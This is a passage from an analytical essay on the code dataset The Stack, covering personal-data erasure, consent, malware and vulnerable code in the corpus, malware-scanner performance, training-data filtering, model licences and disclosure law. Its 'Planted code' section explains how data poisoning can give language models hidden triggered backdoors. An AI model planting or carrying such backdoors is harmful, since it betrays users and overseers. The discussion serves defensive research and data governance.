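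As arborelia also pointed out, BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on version 2.0.1. The EDPB accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model with current methods. It suggests filtering sensitive data from the output instead, which stops the model from revealing the data but leaves it in the model. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the board's candour about this limitation but argues that the board's demands don't always account for it.

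Tom would first have to discover that his number is in the corpus. The inclusion tool covers repositories and their owners, and Tom may not have a GitHub account. He could search the full corpus for the number, but that takes technical skill and is the same search a stranger looking for him would run. If he found the number, he couldn't use the opt-out, because Ana owns the repository. He could send Hugging Face an erasure request under the GDPR, though the documentation for version 3 doesn't mention this.

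Contributors to large projects face a similar obstacle. In the 2026 forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, objected to having their work in the dataset. The contributor couldn't opt out because the repositories belong to the NixOS organisation, and had to ask someone with more authority to do so. Another participant promised to raise the question with the project's Steering Committee, but said they were happy to have their own contributions used to train models. Any decision the committee makes will apply to everyone who has worked on the code.

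Splitting the decision by contributor would be difficult, since many people may have edited the same file. Personal data is easier to separate. The main NixOS repository includes a list of maintainers with their names and, often, their email addresses. Each maintainer could ask Hugging Face to erase their own entry without affecting anyone else's code.

### Erasure and permanent archives

Software Heritage preserves the history of projects as well as their files, and each commit in that history includes its author's name and email address. This creates a problem that The Stack v3 largely avoids. In 2024, transgender developers objected that the archive still showed names they had given up, in some cases after they had corrected the history of their own repositories. Software Heritage's website displays the new name, which hides the old one from casual visitors, but the stored commit is left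 unchanged.

The archive is reluctant to edit the record because hashes link the commits. As miki123211 notes in *YC Companies Scrape GitHub Activity Data and Send Spam Emails to Users*, changing an email address in one commit changes its hash and those of all the commits that follow it. Correcting a name has the same effect.

```
commit 1    old name replaced            new identifier
commit 2    refers to commit 1           new identifier
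commit 3    refers to commit 2           new identifier
files       don't contain the name       same identifiers
```

In a project with 10,000 commits in a single sequence, correcting a name in the 200th would change the identifiers of that commit and the 9,800 after it. Papers and software that use the old identifiers would then point to commits no longer in the archive, and any digital signatures on the changed commits would become invalid.

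Deleting a commit is technically easier than editing it. Commit 2 refers to commit 1 only by its identifier, so an archive could erase commit 1 and leave every later identifier intact. The archive would lose that part of the history, and nobody could check it any more. Someone who knew everything else in the commit might also be able to use the remaining identifier to confirm a guess at the old name. Hashes don't make erasure impossible, so Software Heritage has to decide whether a person's request justifies a gap in the record.

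The law leaves that decision open to argument. An archive that works in the public interest can refuse to erase data if doing so would seriously impair its purpose. It could also argue that the old name is accurate because the original commit contained it. But showing a former name can expose a transgender person to harassment, and most users of the archive need the code and its identifiers, not the name.

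The closest official guidance concerns blockchains, which, like Software Heritage's archive, link records by hashes. The European Data Protection Board adopted its final guidelines on them in July 2026, according to Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The 2025 draft advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. Software Heritage has less excuse for such a conflict than most blockchain operators, because it controls its own archive, while a public blockchain is copied across many independent computers.

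### Opt-in or opt-out

The critics' basic objection is that consent has to come before use. In *Opt-out form*, another thread on a Hugging Face discussion page, a developer called ghisvail argued that The Stack should have been opt-in from the start. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the dataset "consensual" because developers can leave it. ghisvail replied that they had never given permission. "Consensual" is the wrong word, because the dataset includes code from people who don't know it exists and so can't have agreed to its use.

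A later participant in the thread argued that researchers who study people usually have to explain the likely consequences before asking for consent, and that no open-source licence does this for AI training. Apache-2.0 dates from 2004, so developers who chose it early on could hardly have had today's models in mind.

The best reply came from a participant in the NixOS thread, who had learned as a young free-software advocate to imagine their worst enemy using the code in the way they would like least. They argued that a developer who can't accept that should say so when choosing a licence. This argument is strong for code published under MIT in recent years, since its developers know what AI companies do with public code. It is weaker for older projects and doesn't apply to code without a licence.

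Opt-in also faces practical objections. Many repositories are abandoned, and their owners would never answer a request. A corpus of volunteers' code would be much smaller and might represent some kinds of software poorly. Another NixOS participant wanted the project to stay in The Stack because models would then become better at Nix, its configuration language. Opting out also perversely restricts only the builders who are open enough to offer a choice, while a company that trains on its own secret crawl can use the code anyway.

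ghisvail suggested a compromise: a file in each repository, similar to robots.txt, that tells dataset builders whether they may use the code. Developers would need to express their choice only once, and builders could check it before they copied anything. This would work only if builders respected it, and a file added today wouldn't affect existing datasets. But it would be much better than asking every developer to find each new corpus and file a separate request. The EDPB recommends something similar for personal data, in the form of opt-out lists that people can join before collection starts.

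For permissively licensed projects, an opt-out before release is a reasonable default, because the authors have already invited others to copy their work. For code without a licence, opt-in is better, because an author who grants no licence keeps their rights. Neither rule would protect Tom, whose number would enter the corpus without his permission if Ana opted in.

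## Malicious, vulnerable and planted code in public datasets

The Stack's opt-out does little about dangerous code. Someone who has published malware has no reason to ask for its removal, and the people it might harm can't ask because they don't own the repository. Dataset builders who want to exclude such code have to look for it themselves, and checking licences doesn't help them find it.

### Three kinds of harm

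People who worry about "misuse" of a code corpus may mean any of three problems, which have different remedies.

| Problem | Example | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the dataset itself to do harm | A criminal finds Ana's router exploit in The Stack and runs it | Removing exploits, limiting access |
| Someone uses a model trained on the dataset to do harm | A criminal has a code model write ransomware | Filtering the training data, adding safeguards to the model |
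| The data harms people who meant no harm | A programmer accepts insecure code that a model learned from an old project or from a planted file | Removing flawed and planted files, checking the model's output |

A licence filter doesn't reduce the risk of malicious, vulnerable or planted code, because malware can carry an MIT notice. Versions 2 and 3 of The Stack also include code with no licence notice.

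Respectable projects can also contain malicious code. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, had put a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) into two of its releases. Most of the code in those releases was under 0BSD, one of the most permissive licences. The backdoor prompted Vu, Dunlap and colleagues to test how well existing tools detect malicious code (*A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, 2024).

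Dataset builders can't always tell what they should remove. Malware harms the person who runs it, while an exploit harms a target chosen by its user, and that target may have agreed to be tested. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models handle hacking requests, distinguishes three levels of security work. An analysis explains a flaw, a proof of concept shows that someone can trigger it, and an exploit uses it to run code or gain access. Public repositories often use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so builders can't rely on these labels to sort the code.

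### What the malware scans removed

BigCode looked for malware in the training data of both generations of its StarCoder models. Before the release of version 1.2 of The Stack, a detection tool on Hugging Face's site flagged 654 files as unsafe, and BigCode removed them with help from its community. Li and colleagues warn that the dataset may still contain malicious code that the tool missed, and that StarCoder might be able to write malware, a use the model's licence forbids.

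Lozhkov and colleagues scanned the StarCoder2 training data for malware using ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, with extra malware signatures from a group called SaneSecurity. They left out signatures with a high risk of false alarms. The scan covered source code, notebooks, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project). They removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

The second scan removed about 90 times as many files as the first, although the data grew far less than that. Version 2's unlicensed code may contain more malware, but the choice of scanner probably also affected the counts. Neither count is a good estimate of how much malware the data contained.

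Hugging Face warns that The Stack v3 "may contain malicious code" and that people could use models trained on it to generate malware. It describes the steps from crawling to redaction in some detail but doesn't mention a malware scan. It may have run one, since it built version 3 in much the same way as version 2, which was scanned, but users can't be sure.

Other steps removed some malware by accident. The crawler discarded binary files, which ruled out most compiled malware. For the training set, Hugging Face dropped files with very long lines or large blocks of encoded data, which malware authors often use to hide what a program does. It didn't apply those quality filters to the full corpus, so anyone who trains on that version should scan it first.

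### What scanners miss in source code

A malware signature describes a pattern from a known malicious file, such as a sequence of bytes or a combination of phrases. Signatures work well when attackers distribute the same compiled program to thousands of victims. Source code is easier to change, and an attacker who renames variables or rearranges functions may stop the signature from matching without changing what the program does. A newly written program has no signature until somebody has analysed it.

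Vu and colleagues tested five scanners on malicious Python, JavaScript and Ruby packages that attackers had published. They also ran the scanners on up to 1,866 ordinary projects to count false alarms.

| Scanner | Malicious packages detected | Ordinary projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 22 of 30 | 59 of 1,855 (3%) |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 29 of 30 | 1,046 of 1,775 (59%) |
| Malcontent | 16 of 30 | 934 of 1,856 (50%) |
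| Packj | 18 of 29 | 790 of 1,183 (67%) |
| Bandit4Mal (Python only) | 4 of 10 | 286 of 891 (32%) |

VirusTotal did best overall. It combines results from nearly 90 security companies' products, and a package counted as detected if even one product flagged it. BigCode's scan relied on a single antivirus program, so it probably caught a smaller share. The test was also fairly easy, because the samples came from a published collection that security companies had years to study. It used only 30 samples, so VirusTotal's true detection rate could plausibly be between 56% and 86%.

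The poor results for Malcontent are especially credible because some of the researchers work for Chainguard, which makes it. The researchers also note that all these scanners examine code without running it, which may not work on code that its author has deliberately obscured. Running the code in isolation can reveal more, but nobody can do that for billions of files, many of which don't run on their own.

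Language models can judge what code is for, so they may do better. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalTotal*, describe a system that works in three steps:

1. Find the calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run system commands, open network connections or write files.
2. Collect the code connected to each call, including the functions that lead to it and the source of the data it uses.
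3. Give that code to a language model and ask whether it is malicious.

The table shows the share of malicious projects that this system and three older tools detected in each language.

| Tool | Python | JavaScript | Go | Java | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application Inspector | 17% | 65% | 43% | 55% | 64% |
| OSSGadget | 9% | 67% | 23% | 20% | 29% |
| GuardDog | 93% | 84% | not supported | not supported | not supported |
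| MalTotal | 97% | 89% | 88% | 88% | 90% |

Results for older tools depend heavily on the test. OSS-Detect-Backdoor, part of Microsoft's OSSGadget toolkit, caught 29 of 30 samples for Vu and colleagues, but OSSGadget found only 9% of the malicious Python packages for Zhao and colleagues. The two teams may have configured it differently. Most of the eight older tools that Zhao and colleagues tested support only Python or JavaScript, while The Stack v3 covers hundreds of languages.

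MalTotal misses packages that are harmless in themselves but load a malicious component, and it missed a program that launched a separate script containing the attack. It can also mistake administration and testing tools for malware, because they do many of the same things. Ana's router test could easily cause such a false alarm.

False alarms are the bigger obstacle for a large corpus. In the Go, Java and PHP tests, MalTotal wrongly flagged about seven of 298 harmless projects, or 2.3%. Suppose one in a thousand of the 224 million repositories in the full version of The Stack v3 is malicious.

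| | Repositories | Flagged by MalTotal |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 224,000 | about 199,000 |
| Harmless | 223.8 million | about 5.3 million |

Fewer than 4% of the flagged repositories would be malicious. A dataset builder could delete every flagged repository and lose a good deal of useful code, or pay people to review more than five million projects. According to Vu and colleagues, administrators of package registries want a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, and every tool in both studies has a far higher rate.

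Cost is less of an obstacle to scanning than it used to be. Zhao and colleagues used MalTotal to analyse 120,000 GitHub repositories for $338 and found 564 previously unreported malicious ones. At that price, scanning the full corpus would cost about $630,000, although MalTotal supports only five languages. The 564 repositories aren't representative of GitHub, because the researchers chose projects with suspicious signs of popularity.

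### Planted code

Attackers can also publish files in the hope that a company will train a model on them. This is called data poisoning, and the aim may be to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that a small, nearly constant number of planted documents was enough to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Attackers may therefore need only a small, fixed amount of data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

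The experiments tested only a simple, low-stakes behaviour: producing nonsense when triggered. The researchers don't know whether the result holds for much larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code on cue, which earlier work had found harder to achieve. Later stages of training may also weaken a backdoor.

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting particular documents into the training data, rather than producing enough of them. Public code corpora make this easier, because builders accept files from almost any public repository and attackers can release their files under a permissive licence. There appear to be no reported, confirmed cases of someone poisoning a released model through The Stack.

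Near-deduplication may remove repeated copies of a planted file. If someone discovers such a file, good provenance records let every user find and delete it using its commit identifier and content hash.

Accidentally insecure code is probably a much more common problem than planted code. Jahanshahi and Mockus found thousands of outdated files in version 2 whose newer revisions came from commits that mentioned known vulnerabilities. A malware scan wouldn't remove these files, because the code does nothing hostile by itself.

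### How much one dataset adds

The best argument for releasing a code corpus despite these dangers is that it adds little to what attackers already have. The exploits in The Stack v3 were public before its release, and the leading AI models can already find and exploit software flaws, so an attacker doesn't need to train a new model.

The argument is mostly right for someone who uses the dataset directly. Exploits also tend to lose value as people update their software, and the newest ones in The Stack v3 date from August 2025. But many people never update their routers, so an old exploit like Ana's may keep working for years. The dataset also preserves deleted exploits, just as it preserves deleted secrets.

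The argument is even stronger for criminals who want a model. Training a competitive code model on 4.9 trillion tokens takes a lot of computing power, and a group that can afford it can probably also afford to crawl GitHub itself. A group that can't will download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and adapt it. Withholding The Stack would therefore mainly hinder universities and small companies.

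Saying that a dataset's contents were already public can understate what the collection adds. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) brings together 1,554 prompts for testing whether models will write malicious code. Its ethics statement notes that all the prompts had already appeared in earlier benchmarks. But merging four sources and checking every label saves work for users, including malicious ones. The argument that the contents were already public could also be made for almost any single dataset, even if a hundred such releases together made attacks noticeably easier.

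The argument does little to excuse harm to innocent users. A planted or insecure file on GitHub affects the people who find and use it. Once the file is in a popular training set, it can influence every model trained on that set and, through those models, programmers who have never heard of the original project. The dataset's builder is in the best position to reduce that danger.

### What defenders gain from open data

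Public training data lets outsiders look for problems that its builder missed. Jahanshahi and Mockus could audit version 2 of The Stack only because BigCode had published its file list, and nobody outside a company can audit a secret corpus this way. Public access also helps defend against poisoning. Anthropic considers such attacks somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to choose the planted files before the defender inspects the data. The defender's advantage is greater when thousands of people can inspect the data.

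Defenders also need examples of bad code. Zhao and colleagues took their malicious Java, PHP and Go projects from GitHub. *CyberForge* (2026) inserts artificial vulnerabilities into open-source projects to train AI agents for defensive security work. Models trained this way become more capable at cybersecurity, which can also help attackers.

After BigCode identified malicious code, its legal and ethics group chose not to release the files as a separate dataset, even though they might have been useful for security research. Li and colleagues present this as an example of preferring the more responsible option. The decision is easy to defend for an unrestricted download, since a ready-made list would make malware easier for criminals to find. That risk is a less convincing reason to refuse the files to established security researchers.

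If a dataset builder keeps malicious files in a corpus and labels them, companies could use the labels to exclude malware from training, but anyone could also use them to find it. Hugging Face could avoid this risk with The Stack v3 by removing flagged files from the training set without publishing labels for the full corpus.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that security has long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers, who couldn't design an attack for every small target, and that AI agents will remove this limit. In their view, filtering training data can't stop people who control open-weight models or develop hacking abilities themselves, so defenders need those abilities first. But they also want to confine offensive agents to audited test environments, so their argument supports research on attacks but not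 the unrestricted release of everything that research produces.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

The strongest evidence that filtering can make a model less dangerous comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first flagged documents containing at least two keywords from a list. In one version, they removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the total, from the main training data. In another, they reviewed flagged documents in the last stage of training with a small trained classifier and put the harmless ones back.

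The filtered models did much worse on tests of the dangerous topics and as well as before on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

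Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering individual tokens works better than removing whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. In medicine, it was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, though the largest model was tiny by current standards.

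Filtering doesn't always work. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that one attempt was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They conclude from several studies that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but works less well for narrow topics or simple tendencies such as offensive language. They list hacking as an open question because attackers and defenders need such closely related skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives strong coding ability as an example of a valuable skill that people could also misuse for cyberattacks.

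Filtering training data will probably work less well for code than for biology. Someone planning a biological attack needs specific facts, and a model that has never seen them can't easily work them out. Finding a flaw in a program depends more on understanding how programs behave, which a model learns from ordinary code. A model trained on The Stack with every exploit removed could still learn most of what it needs to write exploits.

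Deciding what to remove is also hard. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes marking hazardous passages instead of deleting them, and tests the idea on cybersecurity as well. It separates hands-on attack techniques from conceptual or defensive discussion, partly with a keyword list that includes nmap, Metasploit and Burp Suite. Security staff use these tools every day to test their own systems, so a filter that removed every document mentioning them would also make a model worse at defence.

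Even a successful filter would protect less against hacking than against biological threats. A coding agent normally works by reading files and documentation, so an attacker can give it a description of a flaw or let it search for one. O'Brien and colleagues found this weakness in filtering when they put dangerous information in the prompt.

The StarCoder2 malware scan was much narrower than this kind of filter. It removed about one file in 11,000, while O'Brien and colleagues removed about one document in 12. The scan may have kept some known malware out of the model's training data, but there is little reason to think it made the model noticeably worse at writing malware.

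Companies that train models are better placed than dataset builders to try stronger filtering. They can measure its effect on a particular model and adjust it, without taking exploits away from researchers who need them. If a builder removes security code from a public corpus, defenders lose those examples, while companies with their own crawls can still train on the same files.

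## Terms of use, access limits and disclosure rules

Dataset builders who can't remove every secret and exploit from a corpus can still decide who may download it and on what conditions. Terms of use can forbid uses that open-source licences have to allow, and documentation can warn about what the files contain. BigCode and Hugging Face have used both for The Stack, though their terms for the data deal mainly with licences and removal requests.

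### What users of The Stack accept

Anyone can preview version 1 of The Stack, but to download it they must log in, click "Access repository" and share their username and email address with the maintainers. By clicking, they accept three terms, which AboutCode's *Terms of Use for The Stack* reproduces in full:

1. They must follow the original licence of any code they use, including its attribution clause.
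2. They must switch to the newest usable version when the maintainers remove code.
3. If they share the dataset, they must include these terms and require the recipients to accept them.

Hugging Face uses the email addresses to tell people when the usable version changes. A dataset builder who has to pass on an erasure request under the GDPR needs a similar contact list.

None of the three terms forbids a harmful use. Elsewhere on the page, Hugging Face asks people not to sell personal information or use it for spam, but that request isn't among the terms they click to accept. US courts are generally sceptical of terms that a user could easily miss (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). A federal judge in California recently found that the sign-up and chat screens of Grok, xAI's chatbot, didn't give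 reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, so xAI couldn't rely on them to move a user's privacy suit to Texas (Law360, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). Hugging Face's request is even easier to miss than Grok's terms, because it appears halfway down the dataset's documentation.

Hugging Face's page for the full corpus of version 3 shows no terms to accept at all.

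| | Version 1 | Version 3, full corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Click to accept terms | Yes | None shown |
| Duty to update after removals | Yes | No |
| Duty when sharing a copy | Pass on the terms of use | Pass on the ODC-By licence and its notices |
| Ban on harmful use in the binding terms | No | No |
| Personal data redacted | No | No |

In the training set's documentation, Hugging Face tells researchers not to use personal information "for spamming or other harmful purposes", but ODC-By contains no such rule. ODC-By also doesn't require users to update their copies, so a developer who opts out of version 3 has a weaker claim on existing copies than one who opted out of version 1.

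BigCode was more cautious with its raw data. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), only the project's stewards could use the 102 TB from which BigCode built version 1, while the public could download 6.4 TB of permissively licensed code. Researchers have to request access to the 12,000 code samples in which crowd workers had marked personal data and secrets, and the maintainers decide case by case. The annotations would help a thief find the secrets, but it still seems odd to guard these samples more closely than an unredacted corpus from 224 million repositories.

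### The use restrictions on StarCoder

BigCode put its ban on malware in the licence for its model, StarCoder, and not in the terms for the data. The licence is called OpenRAIL-M, where RAIL stands for "Responsible AI License" and M for "model". It lets people use, change and sell the model for free, but forbids 14 kinds of use, which AboutCode's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement* lists. They include:

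- breaking any applicable law
- generating or spreading malware, or other content meant to harm electronic systems
- generating or spreading personally identifiable information in order to harm others
- publishing generated content without disclosing that a machine produced it
- harassing or impersonating people
- making fully automated decisions in law enforcement or asylum cases.

The rules on malware and personal information depend on intent. A security team that uses StarCoder to write a test for its own routers probably complies. So does a programmer whose model accidentally produces someone's phone number, since the programmer didn't mean to harm that person. The disclosure rule is much broader. BigCode illustrates it with a company that sells a coding assistant, but the wording also covers a programmer who posts one generated function online, so people probably break the rule often.

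StarCoder's licence is meant to pass its use restrictions on to later users. A company that fine-tunes the model and sells the result as a coding assistant must put the same restrictions, or similar ones with the same purpose, into its customers' terms. It must also give recipients a copy of the licence and document its changes. The same duties apply to anyone who trains a new model on StarCoder's output. BigCode acknowledges that, because of these restrictions, the licence isn't open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

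BigCode wrote the agreement as both a copyright licence and a contract. The copyright licence is conditional on complying with the restrictions, so someone who writes malware with the model may infringe copyright. This applies only if copyright protects the model's parameters, which Chae and colleagues think is unlikely because copyright requires a human author. A contract doesn't depend on copyright, but it binds only people who have agreed to it. BigCode therefore makes users click to accept the terms before they can download StarCoder. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes this as a firmer basis than passive notice. Someone who gets the parameters from a friend, without the terms, may not be bound by either the licence or the contract.

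The agreement also states that the training data "is not licensed under this License Agreement". Someone who downloads The Stack and trains a model from scratch therefore does not have to accept the agreement's malware ban.

### What is known of enforcement

Such licences have rarely been enforced on record, and no court appears to have enforced an OpenRAIL licence against anyone for a forbidden use. BigCode acknowledges that StarCoder has no built-in mechanism to prevent such uses. A company that offers the model through an online service can cut off a customer, but nobody can disable a copy on a criminal's own computer.

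It is also unclear who could sue. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's reading of an earlier version of the licence, Mitchell (2023) imagines someone using a modified model to harass a person online. Mitchell couldn't tell whether the victim, the original developer or the company that modified the model could enforce the restrictions. BigCode later rewrote the relevant paragraphs, but its version is still a contract between the user and the licensor and gives no express rights to anyone else. If a criminal used StarCoder to spread Tom's number, Tom would probably have to rely on ordinary privacy or harassment law.

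Licensors would struggle to discover a breach. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, found that 12.1% of the roughly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face had use restrictions. They support such licences but describe tools for checking whether users obey them as "severely lacking". Software can detect a restricted model in a program, but usually not how people use it.

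The restrictions also tend to disappear as people reuse models. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), traced models into about 136,000 GitHub projects. Among projects that used a model whose licence had use restrictions, only 0.4% had a licence of the same kind. The other 99.6% did not necessarily break the rules, because developers can put their own code under MIT and pass on the model's terms separately, and many programs don't redistribute the model at all. Still, the low figure suggests that few users of these programs ever see the restrictions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar drift from restrictive to permissive licences among models derived from one another, and infers that pressure towards openness influences developers more than fear of legal action does.

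A hosting site can enforce a licence without going to court. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. It cited the licence of an underlying project, which was not an OpenRAIL licence but prohibited "religious and political activities". Hugging Face later said that the rightsholder had asked for the removal, though *Moderating Model Marketplaces* found it unclear whether officials had applied pressure. Use restrictions can therefore have real effects, but a site may also enforce a vague one against satire.

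At that time, Hugging Face's content policy also allowed it to restrict malware and content that violated a third party's privacy. It evidently doesn't apply these rules to every file in a large corpus, given its warnings about The Stack.

### When the same file is on GitHub under MIT

Suppose Hugging Face added a malware ban to The Stack's terms, and a criminal wanted Ana's router exploit. Whether the ban applied would depend on where the criminal got the file.

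| Source of Ana's script | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| The Stack, after clicking to accept the terms | Yes, as a contract with Hugging Face |
| A copy of The Stack from someone who passed the terms on | Probably, if the recipient agreed to them |
| A copy of The Stack from someone who left the terms out | Probably not, though that person broke their own agreement |
| Ana's repository on GitHub | No |

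Ana's MIT licence gives permission to "any person obtaining a copy", and Hugging Face can't withdraw that permission because she granted it. Someone who downloads her script from The Stack therefore has it under copyright law. If they broke the terms of use, they would break only their promise to Hugging Face, and they could avoid making that promise by downloading the script from GitHub. They could find the right version using the commit identifier in The Stack's metadata.

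US courts have sometimes enforced contracts over material that the seller didn't own. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on commercial use of telephone listings sold on a CD-ROM, although copyright probably didn't protect the listings. The court noted that the terms wouldn't bind someone who found the disc on the street. When the lyrics site Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions, another appeals court held in 2022 that federal copyright law displaced the contract claim. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, just as Hugging Face doesn't own it in most of The Stack's files. Under that reasoning, a rule about copying or sharing the dataset is more vulnerable than a ban on malware, which doesn't restrict copying.

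An author who releases work under a permissive licence may also struggle to restrict its use through a separate policy. Alibaba's Qwen family made up 19.2% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, according to Chae and colleagues. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but releases most of the models under Apache-2.0 and doesn't mention the policy in their documentation. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad permission often overrides such separate restrictions. If they are right, Hugging Face has even less chance of restricting Ana's code, which it didn't write.

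Ana could put use restrictions in her own licence, and some developers want to. McDuff and colleagues run an online tool for writing such licences, and nearly half of the 308 licences people made with it covered source code. But Ana couldn't withdraw the MIT permission for copies already in circulation. She also couldn't distribute restricted code combined with GPL code, because the GPL doesn't allow extra restrictions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) acknowledges this limit.

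A malware ban on a dataset could still influence universities and companies, which have reputations and lawyers. Mitchell makes the same point about models, arguing that a credible legal threat deters people who can be found and sued. A ban is less likely to deter malware authors, most of whom try hard not to be found.

### Datasheets, governance cards and metadata

Documentation can help careful users know what to check, but it can't stop misuse. A datasheet is a standard set of questions that a builder answers about a dataset, from why they made it to who maintains it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018. Many of the questions concern people, including whether they knew their data was being collected and consented to it.

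In BigCode's governance card, a longer account of how the project made decisions, Hughes and colleagues name consent, privacy and software security as the project's three main social concerns. They devote separate sections to consent and privacy, but cover security only briefly, mainly through the removal process and the model's licence. They also wrongly state that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause. MIT, the most common licence in The Stack, has one, so a user who relied on the card would wrongly conclude that they could drop the attribution notices.

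Metadata standards record licences and other details in a form that software can read. SPDX began as a way to list a program's components and licences, and version 3 also has fields for datasets. The Stack uses SPDX's short licence names, such as `MIT`. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and structure so that machine-learning tools can load it, and has an optional extension for responsible AI.

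| Format | Personal data | Dangerous code |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Detailed questions on people, notice and consent | A general question about unsuitable uses |
| BigCode's governance card | Redaction, access and removal | An address for reporting malicious code |
| SPDX dataset fields | "Yes", "no" or "no assertion" for sensitive personal information, and any anonymisation method | No dedicated field |
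| Croissant with its extension | A description of sensitive personal information | General fields for limitations and social impact |

A builder normally fills in the fields on personal data once for the whole dataset. For a corpus the size of The Stack, the answer will always be that it contains personal data, which doesn't help anyone find a particular person's details. The Stack's licence labels are more useful because Hugging Face gives them for each file. Research on data provenance has a similar gap. Hohensinner and colleagues reviewed 95 publications on the origins of training data and related topics, and found that they seldom discuss privacy.

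### Answering a privacy question with a licence

The NeurIPS checklist has separate questions on safeguards and licences but gives authors little help with code. Its only guidance on scraped datasets, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), is that authors should describe how they avoided releasing "unsafe images". It does not mention passwords or malware, which can appear in source code. Under a further item, on new datasets and other assets, authors should discuss whether and how they obtained consent from the people whose material they used.

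Some papers answer questions about privacy by citing the licence. *Long Code Arena* (2024), a set of benchmarks for code models, states in its datasheet on confidential data that the code comes from permissively licensed repositories, "with the assumption that any data found was intended to be shared freely". It acknowledges that the assumption may be wrong and reports a manual check of the data. For offensive or threatening material, it cites GitHub's acceptable-use policy as well as its own check. That policy is a poor guide to dangerous code, since GitHub knowingly hosts working exploits for security research.

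*Code2LoRA* (2026), which introduces a method for adapting code models to particular projects, also bases its privacy review on permissive licences. It describes identifying information as limited to what the projects' maintainers "chose to embed" in public code, such as contact emails. This is reasonable for a maintainer's own address, but not for someone else's phone number in a maintainer's script, because that person didn't choose to put it there. The review also says that the lack of offensive content in spot checks is consistent with selecting popular, permissively licensed projects. Popularity might explain the result, but a licence has no obvious bearing on whether code is offensive.

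Later work has inherited the same gap from CodeSearchNet. *Taught by the Flawed* points out that the dataset's builders didn't check whether the code was secure. Diera and colleagues reuse the corpus and don't mention personal data or credentials in their ethics section.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents, handles licensing and privacy separately. It draws only on public repositories whose developers had opted in to recording their sessions and whose licences allowed redistribution. One tool removed names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another removed credentials. Stanford's ethics board reviewed the study and found it exempt from full review. Automatic redaction will have missed some details, but it had a good chance of catching a phone number or an access key.

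### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU and California both require AI developers to publicly describe their training data. These rules apply to companies that offer models or AI systems, not to people who only publish datasets, so Hugging Face doesn't have to make either disclosure merely for releasing The Stack.

The EU's AI Act requires training-data summaries for general-purpose AI models, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes. Article 53 calls for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, and open-source models aren't exempt. Under the template the European Commission published in July 2025, developers must name the larger public datasets they used and list the web domains from which they scraped the most content. They must also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since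 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 covers generative AI systems available to the public in the state. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information (Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026)).

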